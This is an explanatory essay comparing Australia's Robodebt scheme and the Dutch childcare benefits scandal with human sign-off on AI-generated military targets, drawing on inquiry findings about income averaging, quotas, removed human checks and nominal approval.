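# Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and human approval of AI-generated military targets

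## How the two welfare schemes and AI target generation work, in outline

Robodebt was a scheme in which the Australian government, between 2015 and 2019, claimed money back from people who had received welfare payments, often money they had never owed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority stopped and reclaimed the childcare benefit of tens of thousands of parents whom it wrongly took for fraudsters. Both governments acted on large numbers of people based on flags, which are marks or scores that a system uses to single out a person, file or object for action or closer checking.

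Some armed forces now choose what to attack in a similar way. In target generation, AI software helps produce lists of people, buildings or objects that could be attacked, and people approve or refuse them. The three processes follow the same sequence, although the institutions have little in common and a wrong debt is a very different harm from a wrong strike. A system uses data to flag a case, a person may or may not review it, and the outcome affects whoever or whatever was flagged.

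### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid out welfare benefits, proposed Robodebt in February 2015. The cabinet included it in that year's budget as the main item in a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Catherine Holmes, who led the later public inquiry, described how the scheme worked in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which Tasmanian Times reprinted in part. The department got employers' reports of each recipient's earnings from the Australian Taxation Office, and a computer compared them with what the recipient had declared. If the figures differed, the department sent the recipient a letter with instructions to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient gave no explanation or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period (income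 averaging) and calculated how much benefit the person should have received. The department treated anything it had paid above that amount as a debt and added a 10 per cent penalty. To collect the money, it made deductions from current benefits, seized tax refunds and used debt collectors.

Data matching predated Robodebt. Before 2015, staff selected about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the most likely overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more exact pay records before the department could raise a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It had 866,857 mismatches to work through for the first three financial years alone.

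The government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed. In 2020 it announced refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people, and it wrote off A$1.751 billion of debts in total. Other counts of those affected are higher: about 450,000 according to SBS News in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), and more than 500,000 according to prime minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. These counts may include people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything, since the 381,000 covers only people who got money back, but neither source explains its figure. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million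 in compensation, in addition to roughly A$112 million from an earlier settlement. According to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department, the first payments will start in October 2026 and some will run into 2028.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit dates from 2005. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the conditions, and the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration awards the benefit, pays it and, where necessary, recovers it. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives found in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) that the department's computer systems were so poor in the early years that it could verify claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

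A parent could come under scrutiny in two ways. One was through the risk classification model, a self-learning program that scored applications and passed the highest-scoring ones to officials for manual handling. The department stepped up these checks after the spring of 2013, when the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had drawn Dutch benefits using fake addresses. The other was through the parent's childcare agency. If an anti-fraud team called the CAF suspected an agency, the department could stop benefits for all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated them individually.

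Officials then handled the cases, asking for documents and looking for mistakes, such as a missing signature or a gap in the share of the cost that parents had to pay themselves. One mistake was enough for the department to set the benefit at zero, and the parent then had to repay a whole year's money already spent on childcare. If the department thought malice or gross negligence was likely, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the full sum in 24 monthly instalments. Parents who could not keep up the payments risked the seizure of their cars and the forced sale of their homes.

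The department abandoned this "all or nothing" policy in late 2019. Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, 2023). A second parliamentary inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as the executive in its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). By the end of 2025 the recovery office had assessed all of the more than 69,000 people who had come forward, according to a government letter to the Dutch parliament. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), parliament's upper house, that the office had by then paid out over €1.7 billion. Recognised victims received €40,400 on average, and about 60 per cent received the flat minimum of €30,000.

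It is now disputed how many of the 44,000 people who received compensation were victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to sources of the newspaper NRC, 20,000 or more were not. The recovery office had counted these parents as victims because it assumed that the tax authority had stopped their benefit without writing to them first, but the tax authority's own letter records indicate that it had written to many of them. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file.

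### Target generation

Planned targeting in the United States and NATO follows roughly the same steps, though armed forces differ in the details. A commander sets the aims. Intelligence analysts look for people, places and equipment whose loss to the enemy would serve those aims, build a file on each, and nominate candidates for a target list. Other staff check whether the intelligence is sound, whether they have the right building, who else is in or near it, and whether the law of war and the force's rules of engagement permit an attack. Legal advisers give an opinion, planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander of sufficient rank approves, changes or rejects the strike. Analysts then assess the damage. When a target appears at short notice, a smaller team may go through much the same steps in minutes.

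A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision formally to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* observes, from reports out of war zones, that armed forces are increasingly building AI into their decisions. AI can be used at several points in the targeting chain. The earliest is the search, in which a program sifts drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages or phone records and marks people or buildings that resemble known targets. Other programs rank the candidates, match weapons to them or suggest a time to strike. Once a program does the searching, the nomination that reaches the approver is itself a flag, and the number of nominations no longer depends on how many analysts the force employs. Automation had the same effect in Robodebt, which went from 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week.

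Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets using its own sensors, so nobody approves the particular target. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, and Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, both point out that most of the debate about military AI has been about such weapons, and that systems that support human decisions have had less attention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they may use AI tools in doing so. It adds that such tools may help to reduce civilian harm if they are properly designed and used. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, take up the harder question of whether people still exercise their own judgement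 when they use these tools.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | AI target generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Employers' pay reports and recipients' declarations | Benefit applications; suspicions about childcare agencies | Images, intercepts, phone records |
| Flag | Mismatch between the two figures | High risk score, or use of a suspect agency | Nomination as a target |
| Human step before the consequence | In most cases little or none | Officials examine documents (in agency cases, often only after the payments stop) | Staff check, a commander approves |
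| Consequence | Debt, penalty, collection | Loss and repayment of the benefit | Attack |
| If the person concerned stays silent | Debt | Loss of the benefit | The person usually does not know of the nomination |

The difference in the bottom row is important. A welfare recipient usually got a letter and could in principle answer it, even if that worked badly. People on a target list get no letter, so someone inside the organisation has to notice a wrong nomination before the strike.

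### Real and nominal sign-off

Human sign-off is a person's approval of a case before the organisation acts on it. To reach a different result, that person needs time, information and authority, and the sign-off is nominal if any one of these is missing.

Time means enough time to do the check the case needs, given how many other cases are waiting. Getting old pay records from a former employer takes days or weeks, while comparing two photographs may take a minute. Information means evidence other than the flag. An approver who sees a name and a score, but none of the intercepts behind the score, can only repeat the software's result. Authority depends partly on the rules and partly on what happens to people who refuse. A checker has no authority if the instructions allow only one outcome, and very little if superiors count every refusal as a failure.

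The Dutch case shows that sign-off can fail because the checker lacks authority, even when the checker can see the file. An official who thought a missing signature was an honest mistake had almost no legal room to act on that view. The department had chosen the strict reading of the law, the country's highest administrative court had upheld that reading, and the law contained no hardship clause.

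A high approval rate does not by itself prove that human sign-off is a formality. If 99 flags in 100 are correct, a careful checker will approve those 99. It matters whether the checker would catch the incorrect one, and this cannot be determined from the approval rate.

Automation bias, unlike nominal sign-off, is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. In both cases they had the evidence and could have said no. More time, fuller files and protection for people who refuse would turn nominal sign-off into real sign-off, but a person who had all of these might still defer to the machine. A checker can also reach the same answer as the machine for unrelated reasons, for instance because the whole office expects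 claimants to cheat. These cases look alike from the outside because in each one the machine raises a flag, a person approves it and harm follows.

### Two common errors about the welfare cases

In Robodebt, a computer applied rules that people had written, and those rules changed only when someone rewrote them. It used no machine learning, though commentators often cite it as a failure of AI. The Royal Commission called it "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid", in passages quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

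In most Robodebt cases there was little or no human sign-off, so human checkers approving bad cases were not the main reason the scheme failed. Clarke's case study describes an automated inference that led to an automated decision and then to automated action. Staff were more involved in 2015, when the department ran a manual version, and later, when the online platform failed and the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. But even in the manual version, the department relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond.

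In the Dutch scheme, the risk classification model picked the applications that officials would examine, and the officials decided the claims. Parents could also come under suspicion through their childcare agency, without a high risk score. *Robodebt*, public-administration scholar Moynihan's account of the Australian scheme, therefore overstates the model's role when it mentions in passing the "child benefits algorithm problems in the Netherlands". Even so, the Dutch data protection regulator established in 2020 that the model's use of nationality had been improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. Parents lost their homes even though officials made the decisions, which complicates the lesson people most readily take from Robodebt, that humans should be kept in the loop. Moynihan recommends this too, but has in mind staff who can raise the alarm about a failing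 system, which is much more than approving cases one by one.

The two schemes broke down at different points, and it is not obvious which of them, if either, resembles a commander's approval of a target that software has proposed. Some causes of failure were specific to welfare administration. For example, averaging went wrong because Australian law tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and armies have no equivalent rule. Other causes, such as a required number of cases per week or a checker who sees only the flag, could occur in any organisation that acts on flags in bulk, including a military headquarters. It is harder to tell whether the things that eventually stopped the welfare schemes are specific to welfare. In Australia, stopping the scheme required recipients who knew they had been accused, still had the letter, and could take the government to court.

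## What the Robodebt inquiry found about quotas and the removal of human checks

Most of the evidence on why Australia's welfare department removed its own officers from debt decisions comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could legally compel testimony and documents. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents in response. Holmes, the commissioner, heard 115 witnesses in 303 hours of hearings, according to Tasmanian Times, and received 1,099 submissions.

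An inquiry like this is good at establishing who knew what and when, because officials wrote most of the emails and drafts long before they had to defend them. It is less able to measure the effect of removing human checks, because nobody compared Robodebt's error rates with and without them. Although a newly elected government set up the Commission to examine its predecessors' scheme, much of the most damaging evidence came from the department's own files. Holmes also drew conclusions about people's motives, which some of them disputed. She did not assume that the experience of the frontline staff who came forward was universal, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of her report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released.

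### How averaging turned a true declaration into a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefit. She correctly declares zero income for each fortnight on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging divides that by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

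Suppose also that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. (The real rules were more complicated.) An income of A$1,000 then reduces the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight. The department paid her the full benefit for 13 fortnights, so the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × 450 = A$5,850. The 10 per cent penalty adds A$585 and brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

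If the employer had reported exactly when the job began and ended, averaging would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked, and no debt would have appeared. But employers only had to specify the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report on averaging for the Commission, points out in The Conversation that the method worked particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

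Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same simplified rules, someone who stays on benefit all year and earns A$600 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$250 in benefit every second fortnight. Averaging treats this person as earning A$300 every fortnight and reduces the benefit by A$100 each time, so the total reduction over two fortnights is A$50 too small. The large false debts arise when people move between work and benefit, because averaging then moves wages from fortnights when they received no benefit to fortnights when they did.

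The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. That figure includes differences of any size, so it does not show how inaccurate a typical debt was, but the Commission still concluded that averaging overwhelmingly produced inaccurate results. Holmes considered averaging legitimate if other evidence showed that the result matched the person's actual earnings, for instance if the recipient confirmed having had a regular income throughout the period.

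### Five departures from earlier practice

The overview of Holmes's report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), lists five differences between Robodebt and the earlier file reviews. The main one was how the department used tax data. Before 2015, a mismatch between the employer's figure and the recipient's was a reason to open the file. Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as the primary evidence of what someone had earned, and could raise a debt on it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

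The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officers used to investigate mismatches, but under Robodebt the recipient received a gross income figure and a period of employment, which could be wrong, and had to produce the details that contradicted it. Some of the earnings were five years old, and the department's website had told people that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help. Some recipients were on bad terms with a former boss, or were embarrassed to reveal they had been on welfare. The department could still have demanded the records from employers, and was in a much better position than recipients to get them.

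Before Robodebt, officers had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it gave the right figure. The new system applied it automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that the department accepted. Most debts came to depend on averaging, although officials later defended it as a "last resort".

The fourth change was the removal of compliance officers. The department expected to conduct most reviews entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible and preferably none. The system's designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online, and the department told compliance officers to direct people there too. Holmes found that the expected savings depended on minimising contact with staff.

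Finally, the reviews reached back about five years, whereas earlier ones had dealt with one year at a time. Later budget updates added another five financial years to the original three. Officials seem to have reasoned that, since each past year contained hundreds of thousands of mismatches, each must contain a great deal of money to recover. Holmes said this was wrong because a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining files therefore probably had a lower base rate, which is the share of a population that really has the property a system is looking for, in this case a sizeable overpayment.

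These changes made each other worse. An officer who asked the woman's employer for its payroll records would have seen that her wages stopped after 13 fortnights, and the averaged figure would have done no harm. Without an officer to do this, she had to find the records herself, and the more years the department went back, the less likely she was to still have them.

### When nobody answered the letter

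People who did not respond within 21 days automatically received a debt, according to The Canberra Times. The debt notice did not explain how the department had calculated the amount. Current recipients then had 28 days to agree to a repayment arrangement before the department automatically began to deduct money from their benefits. Computers also generated the vast majority of the notices the department used to seize tax refunds and savings, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The debt collectors worked on commission. A person could therefore miss a letter and lose money months later without any official having considered whether the debt was real.

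People had many ordinary reasons for not answering. The department wrote to former recipients at the postal address it had on file or through an online government account, but some had moved or no longer checked the account. Some did not understand what the department wanted, and some thought their dealings with Centrelink, its payments service, had ended years before. Answering did not always help. The department asked people to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned, and many did so because the annual total was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would average the amount and use it to raise a debt.

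In May and June 2015 the department ran a pilot, first with 1,000 recipients and then with 1,600, in which staff did by hand what the online system would later do. About 60 per cent did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Holmes called this result alarming. The Commission reasoned that if the full scheme had the same response rate, about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, because they depended on averaging.

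The actual figure was higher. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Much of the difference may be because the later figure also included people who had logged on and confirmed the annual total, while the pilot's figure covered only people who did not respond.

The public argument at the time was about the department's disclosure that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 eventually led to a debt. Critics described the remainder as a 20 per cent error rate. The department denied that there was an error rate, since the first letter only asked for information. But the 80 per cent figure also made the scheme look more accurate than it was, because it included every debt that existed only because someone had not replied.

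### Targets for reviews and savings

A processing quota is a required number of cases, debts, savings or targets within a set time. Robodebt had two, both for the program as a whole. The department undertook to review all 866,857 mismatches from the first three financial years, and the budget proposal put the gross savings from those reviews at A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review.

The department could not have met the quota with its old methods. At 20,000 files a year, 866,857 reviews would have taken 43 years, while at 20,000 letters a week they would take 43 weeks. It could have hired more officers, but their salaries would have reduced the savings. The department could therefore meet the quota only by leaving most cases unchecked by any officer. The quota did harm mainly through this change to the scheme's design, though it also hurried the officers who still checked cases.

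By 2014 the department's compliance branch was under increasing pressure to carry out more reviews, and its staff came up with the idea that became Robodebt. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had made clear that he wanted savings from his portfolio. He approved further work on the proposal on 20 February 2015, and officials had a draft for cabinet by 3 March. The cabinet's budget committee approved the package on 25 March, along with many other measures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports 51 budget proposals from that portfolio.

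The push for speed and savings also affected what the cabinet was told. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with it. The draft for cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, knew this was misleading. In its view, she stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the proposal and that the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging. Campbell told the inquiry that her failure to correct the document was an oversight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct but that two other officials had.

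Once the scheme was running, managers judged its success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Neither measure showed whether a debt was correct, so a false debt counted as a completed review and a saving, at least until someone got it overturned. An officer who spent two weeks obtaining payslips and found no debt would have completed one review and saved nothing. During 2016 senior managers told the minister that the department was completing unprecedented numbers of reviews but, according to the Commission, left out staff concerns and the system's faults.

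Staff also drafted a brief for Campbell on the pilot results, but an email of 25 November 2015 recorded that it would not go to her. Holmes could not establish why. Campbell might have heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or her subordinates might have been afraid to give her bad news, a fear that one of them described in evidence. The department had already started a manual version of the scheme on 1 July 2015, directly after the pilot, which dramatically increased the use of averaging. It opened the online version to everyone in September 2016 without having properly evaluated either the pilot or the manual version.

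Tenille Collins, who had helped to develop the proposal, told the Commission that she tried to stop the automatic debts by having the 21-day process switched off in December 2016, and that it stayed off until late 2017. By Collins's account in The Canberra Times, when she admitted this in March 2017 to Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary of the department, Golightly was "furious" and screamed at her for about an hour. This is one person's recollection, and the dates do not quite match the Commission's chronology, in which the department suspended averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review.

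Apart from this episode, the Commission found more broadly that stopping was "never an option" because of the continued focus on savings and numbers and on keeping the promises made in the budget. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from February 2016, believed that the cabinet's decision obliged him to carry out the scheme. Holmes accepted that he believed this, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister. A later inquiry into the conduct of individual public servants similarly concluded that they had probably drowned out criticism "to pursue an operational objective" (quoted in The New Daily, 2024).

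The targets alone do not explain what went wrong. The Commission heard that tight timetables were not unusual in government policy development, and an agency can have a savings target without demanding money from people who owe none. In this case, officials had promised a sum before they knew how much people owed, and averaging was the only method that could appear to produce it. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion over the financial years 2014–15 to 2021–22 but achieved an estimated A$406 million. Running the scheme and winding it back cost about A$971 million, so the scheme lost roughly A$565 million.

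### What the remaining staff could do

The officers in the manual version and the temporary workers who joined from 2017 still handled cases, and their experience shows how much one worker could do about a wrong debt.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, became concerned that the new process did not gather all the information an officer needed to investigate a mismatch and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with her director and assistant director. She wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her as adding that this amounted to asking them to commit fraud. In early 2017 Campbell emailed all staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated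 debts. Taylor replied that the methods had changed dramatically in the previous 18 months. She retired in mid-2017. The Canberra Times reports that before retiring she had warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable.

The account of what Taylor saw in individual files is her own testimony, but it is on record that she raised her concerns repeatedly. The Commission found that Campbell's assurance to staff was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with what Taylor told her. Taylor's case helps separate the possible causes of failure because she did not defer to the computer. By her account, she had evidence that some debts were false, but she lacked the authority to act on it.

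Another Centrelink worker made a more specific allegation to a journalist in January 2017. According to a summary of the complaint, the system counted some income twice because it failed to match employers' names, included income it should have left out, miscalculated what people had received and wrongly charged the penalty. The worker also alleged that managers' instructions made errors harder to correct, because officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the recipient or employer had already supplied.

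Such a ban, if it existed, would largely explain why the remaining staff caught so little. The evidence for it is mixed. Holmes independently confirmed several of the technical faults, including the double counting. Taylor had complained inside the department a year earlier, apparently for her own reasons, about something very close to the ban. But the department's media statement dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect, and the Commission did not go as far as finding that the ban existed. It took the manual check that the department introduced soon afterwards as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid, but did not name the alleged ban as one of them.

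Anonymous submissions to the inquiry describe managers who did not want to hear objections. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, quotes a former employee whose colleagues objected to averaging at staff meetings and "were told to shut up and just do our job". Another eventually stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong. One said the department dismissed them for speaking out. Nobody cross-examined these people, and those who resented the scheme most were perhaps the most likely to write in. Still, the submissions are consistent with Taylor's signed account, and the Commission found that the department's culture discouraged even its lawyers from giving independent advice.

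The temporary workers had less experience. The government did not want more permanent public servants, so from 2018 the department also used labour-hire firms to fill the gaps. Some staff told the Commission that their training was inadequate, and that they risked making wrong decisions and giving people wrong advice about their rights. The officers who did the old file reviews had known how to investigate a discrepancy and had the powers to do so, and hiring people to answer the telephone did not restore that check.

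### Whether a human check would have prevented the harm

Holmes found that Robodebt's initial automation, which removed the human element, was "a key factor in the harm it did". Comparison with earlier practice gives good support for this finding. Officers who investigated a mismatch before raising a debt had a real chance of discovering that it was innocent. Under the automated version, the department demanded an explanation without first investigating the mismatch.

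But human involvement would not have been enough by itself. In the manual version of 2015, officers too raised a debt when a recipient did not respond, and Taylor's complaints date from this period. The department had therefore already removed part of the human check, the investigation, before the online system existed. It removed the investigators later.

In 2017, Tudge added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The Commission accepted that he did this partly to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair the scheme's reputation and avoid scrutiny of its basic features. Services Australia lists two later versions of the program: Employment Income Confirmation, which began in February 2017, and Check and Update Past Income, which began in October 2018.

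One result improved under the first of these versions. About 48 per cent of people who received an initial letter ended up without a debt, up from about 20 per cent in the second half of 2016. The manual step may have contributed, but the department changed other things in the same period, including how easily people could reach staff by telephone, and the figures do not separate the effects.

The department still used averaging to calculate between about 52 and 66 per cent of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20. The figure for January 2017 was higher, at 76 per cent, but it may not be strictly comparable because it is a share of the people who had gone through the system rather than of debts. An officer at the manual step might have noticed that the system had counted an employer twice. But if the file contained no payslips, the averaged figure still counted as proof of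 a debt under the department's rules, which gave the officer no reason to refuse it. The government gave up averaging in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence.

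## What the Dutch parliamentary inquiries found about fraud policy and proof

The Australian department could meet its savings target only if most cases never reached an officer. By contrast, from April 2014 the Dutch tax authority's Benefits department took on the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff to check claims. Parents could still have to repay tens of thousands of euros because a single document was missing. Two parliamentary inquiries investigated how this happened.

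### Two inquiries with different questions

The first inquiry, by eight members of the Dutch House of Representatives, produced *Unprecedented injustice*. The members had from July to December 2020 to find out what ministers and the most senior officials had known about the treatment of parents, what they had ordered, and why the treatment lasted so long. They questioned ministers, officials and other insiders under oath and demanded documents from eight ministries, but only those that had reached the level of deputy director-general or above. Their remit excluded the conduct of lower-ranking officials, as well as blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality. The finance ministry delivered most of its folders after the inquiry's deadline of 1 September and blacked out parts of many documents. The report is therefore much better evidence of what reached the top of the ministries than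 of how officials handled individual files.

The second inquiry began in February 2022 to establish how the scandal could have happened, a question the first had left open. It covered some thirty years of fraud policy across social security, including discriminatory risk profiles, the sharing of personal data and the House's own role. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, this type of inquiry is parliament's most powerful instrument for scrutinising the government, because witnesses must appear and can be prosecuted for lying. The members held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023 and published *Blind to people and justice* in February 2024. They were less interested in who was to blame, although they insist in the foreword that individuals' choices led to the events (Dutch House of Representatives). MPs were partly judging their own institution, which makes their findings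 against parliament more credible than an acquittal would have been.

### Pressure to find fraud, and to pay for the search

The Bulgarian gang of 2013, whose fraud set off the hardest phase, had claimed housing and healthcare benefit, not childcare benefit. Politicians had been getting tougher on fraud since at least 2010, when a new coalition promised to recover wrongly paid benefits "regardless of the level of fraud" and also cut the tax authority's budget. After the Bulgarian case, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, went to the Benefits department with its senior managers and told staff that enough was enough. The cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, which Rutte chaired. His officials urged him to tell colleagues that "everything, but everything must be done to limit fraud".

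In late 2013 those ministers sent parliament a milder letter that distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action that started from trust. By then the department's hard approach was already in full operation, and the 2020 inquiry found that the ministers' committee had almost no influence on it. Rutte conceded in his testimony that the emphasis on fraud may have made staff feel they could cross boundaries. In February 2014 the tax authority's own anti-fraud managers lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the Benefits department, said that employees were under great pressure to tackle fraud and that he had believed fraud was very widespread.

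The extra checks also had to find enough errors to cover their cost. In 2013 the finance ministry drew up what it called a business case. The department would get €25 million a year for more monitoring, including €16.5 million from the childcare budget, and would recoup the full €25 million each year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. Managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. Unlike Robodebt's savings target, the plan included money for staff to do the checks.

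The inquiry heard one example of the harm this did. On her second day as director of Benefits, in December 2018, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 parents' objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on checks so that the department could complete the business case. Meeting the target therefore took staff away from the objections through which parents might have had wrong decisions corrected.

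It is less clear how many debts the target produced. Blankestijn testified that the revenue came from regular work, such as turning down applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. Weekers thought the business case acceptable as long as nobody treated it as a target, and a perverse incentive if they did. An advisory committee under J.P.H. Donner, which reported on the affair in 2019 and 2020, had described it as a wholly inappropriate incentive that led to a form of moral corruption. The 2024 inquiry agreed that such business cases had encouraged organisations to look for more fraud, "even where none existed". But €25 million was about one per cent of what the government had been budgeting for childcare benefit alone, so the sum can hardly explain the hard line by itself. (A new fraud law that took effect in January 2013 was also meant to bring in €25 million a year from childcare benefit.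 Several witnesses said that it gave the department no financial reason to be stricter.)

### Everyone who used the agency

The tax authority set up the CAF, an anti-fraud team, in August 2013 to go after "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. The team took tips from tax staff and municipal health inspectors, visited childminders and agencies, and made recommendations. It could not stop a benefit itself. Its investigations of childcare agencies hardly ever led to a prosecution, but they often led the Benefits department to stop the parents' benefits.

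Until mid-2016 the department extensively used a "soft stop". It set a date when benefits would end for every client of the agency, and each parent had until then to prove they were entitled to them.

Senior officials knew that this would catch innocent people. In their first report, in 2013, the anti-fraud managers wrote that the innocent would suffer with the guilty and that this should be prevented as much as possible, but they did not say how. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the tax authority's managing director, described the clients in a typical CAF case as 80 per cent bad and 20 per cent good. He told the 2020 inquiry that he had no particular evidence for the figures and had meant them as a warning. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach anyway. The managers resolved to raise the matter with politicians. It stayed on their list of action points for a long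 time and then disappeared, and the inquiry could not establish what had happened to it.

The case known as CAF 11 shows how weak the suspicion could be. In 2011 municipal inspectors twice reported concerns about a childminding agency called Dadim. The CAF visited sixteen childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014 the managers responsible for enforcement decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents, and one of them, who also worked for the CAF, signed the order with little or no reasoning. Officials did not inspect the agency itself until late May. After that inspection they consulted the fiscal police and the public prosecutor and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim, but the checks on the parents continued. Even if the agency had been fraudulent, as Blokpoel's guess assumed, that guess would mean some 60 of these 302 families had done nothing wrong.

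The Ministry of Social Affairs used parents in a similar way to force poorly performing childminding agencies out of business. Its minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the project in early 2014. One of the project's two methods was to stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would lose their income. The planners already knew that about 80 per cent of the agencies had no timesheets, so they could be sure of finding errors. These parents appeared in the project documents as "parents committing fraud". Asscher testified that he had seen repayments as an unfortunate effect of the system and had not realised that officials were using them as an instrument.

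For years ministers and senior officials treated CAF 11 as an isolated case. In August 2019 officials reported that they knew of 8,405 parents in other CAF cases, 4,527 of whom had outstanding tax or benefit debts.

### Demands for documents

A parent who got a stop letter had to send in many documents: the contract with the childminder, timesheets, invoices and proof of each payment. In 2017, the National Ombudsman's investigation of CAF 11 found that if something was wrong with them, the department refused the benefit without saying which document was missing or inaccurate, so parents could hardly write a proper objection.

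The department had also decided in 2013 not to send reminders in these intensive checks, and it gave parents no chance to correct mistakes. The Donner committee concluded that officials had designed the checks mainly to detect failings that could justify a refusal. If a parent objected, the department could take up to two years to respond, and the people who assessed the objection were not independent of those who had made the first decision. Weekly CAF reports described it as improbable that parents had acted in good faith or could show that their applications were in order, and included the phrase "Licence to disturb". Blankestijn asked for a more professional tone. Veld also received the reports but did nothing about them.

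Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the CAF 11 parents, won a case before the country's highest administrative court in March 2017. The tax authority had promised her a letter listing the information still missing. In May she received, by her account, "just another request for information", and she broke off the talks. The law already required the department to give parents a second chance to provide documents. It started doing this in CAF cases and other intensive checks after the Ombudsman's report, and more broadly only in 2020.

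### The all-or-nothing rule

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and the benefit covered the rest. Under the Childcare Act, the amount of the benefit depended on those costs and on what the parents could afford. The Act had no rule for parents who could prove only some of their costs.

In 2009 the department suspected several large childminding agencies of offering "free" childcare, in which parents paid little or nothing. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. He advised it to award a lower amount and assess each case individually, but called the strict reading of the law, under which they would get nothing, "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed these parents were committing fraud. It did not put this choice to ministers. It defended the choice in court, and the judges of the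 Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted it. The department then applied the same rule to parents who had made administrative errors, and the judges accepted that too.

The rule was so costly because a second law, the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, required parents to repay everything they had received above the amount due. Once the department had set the year's benefit at zero, they had to repay all of it.

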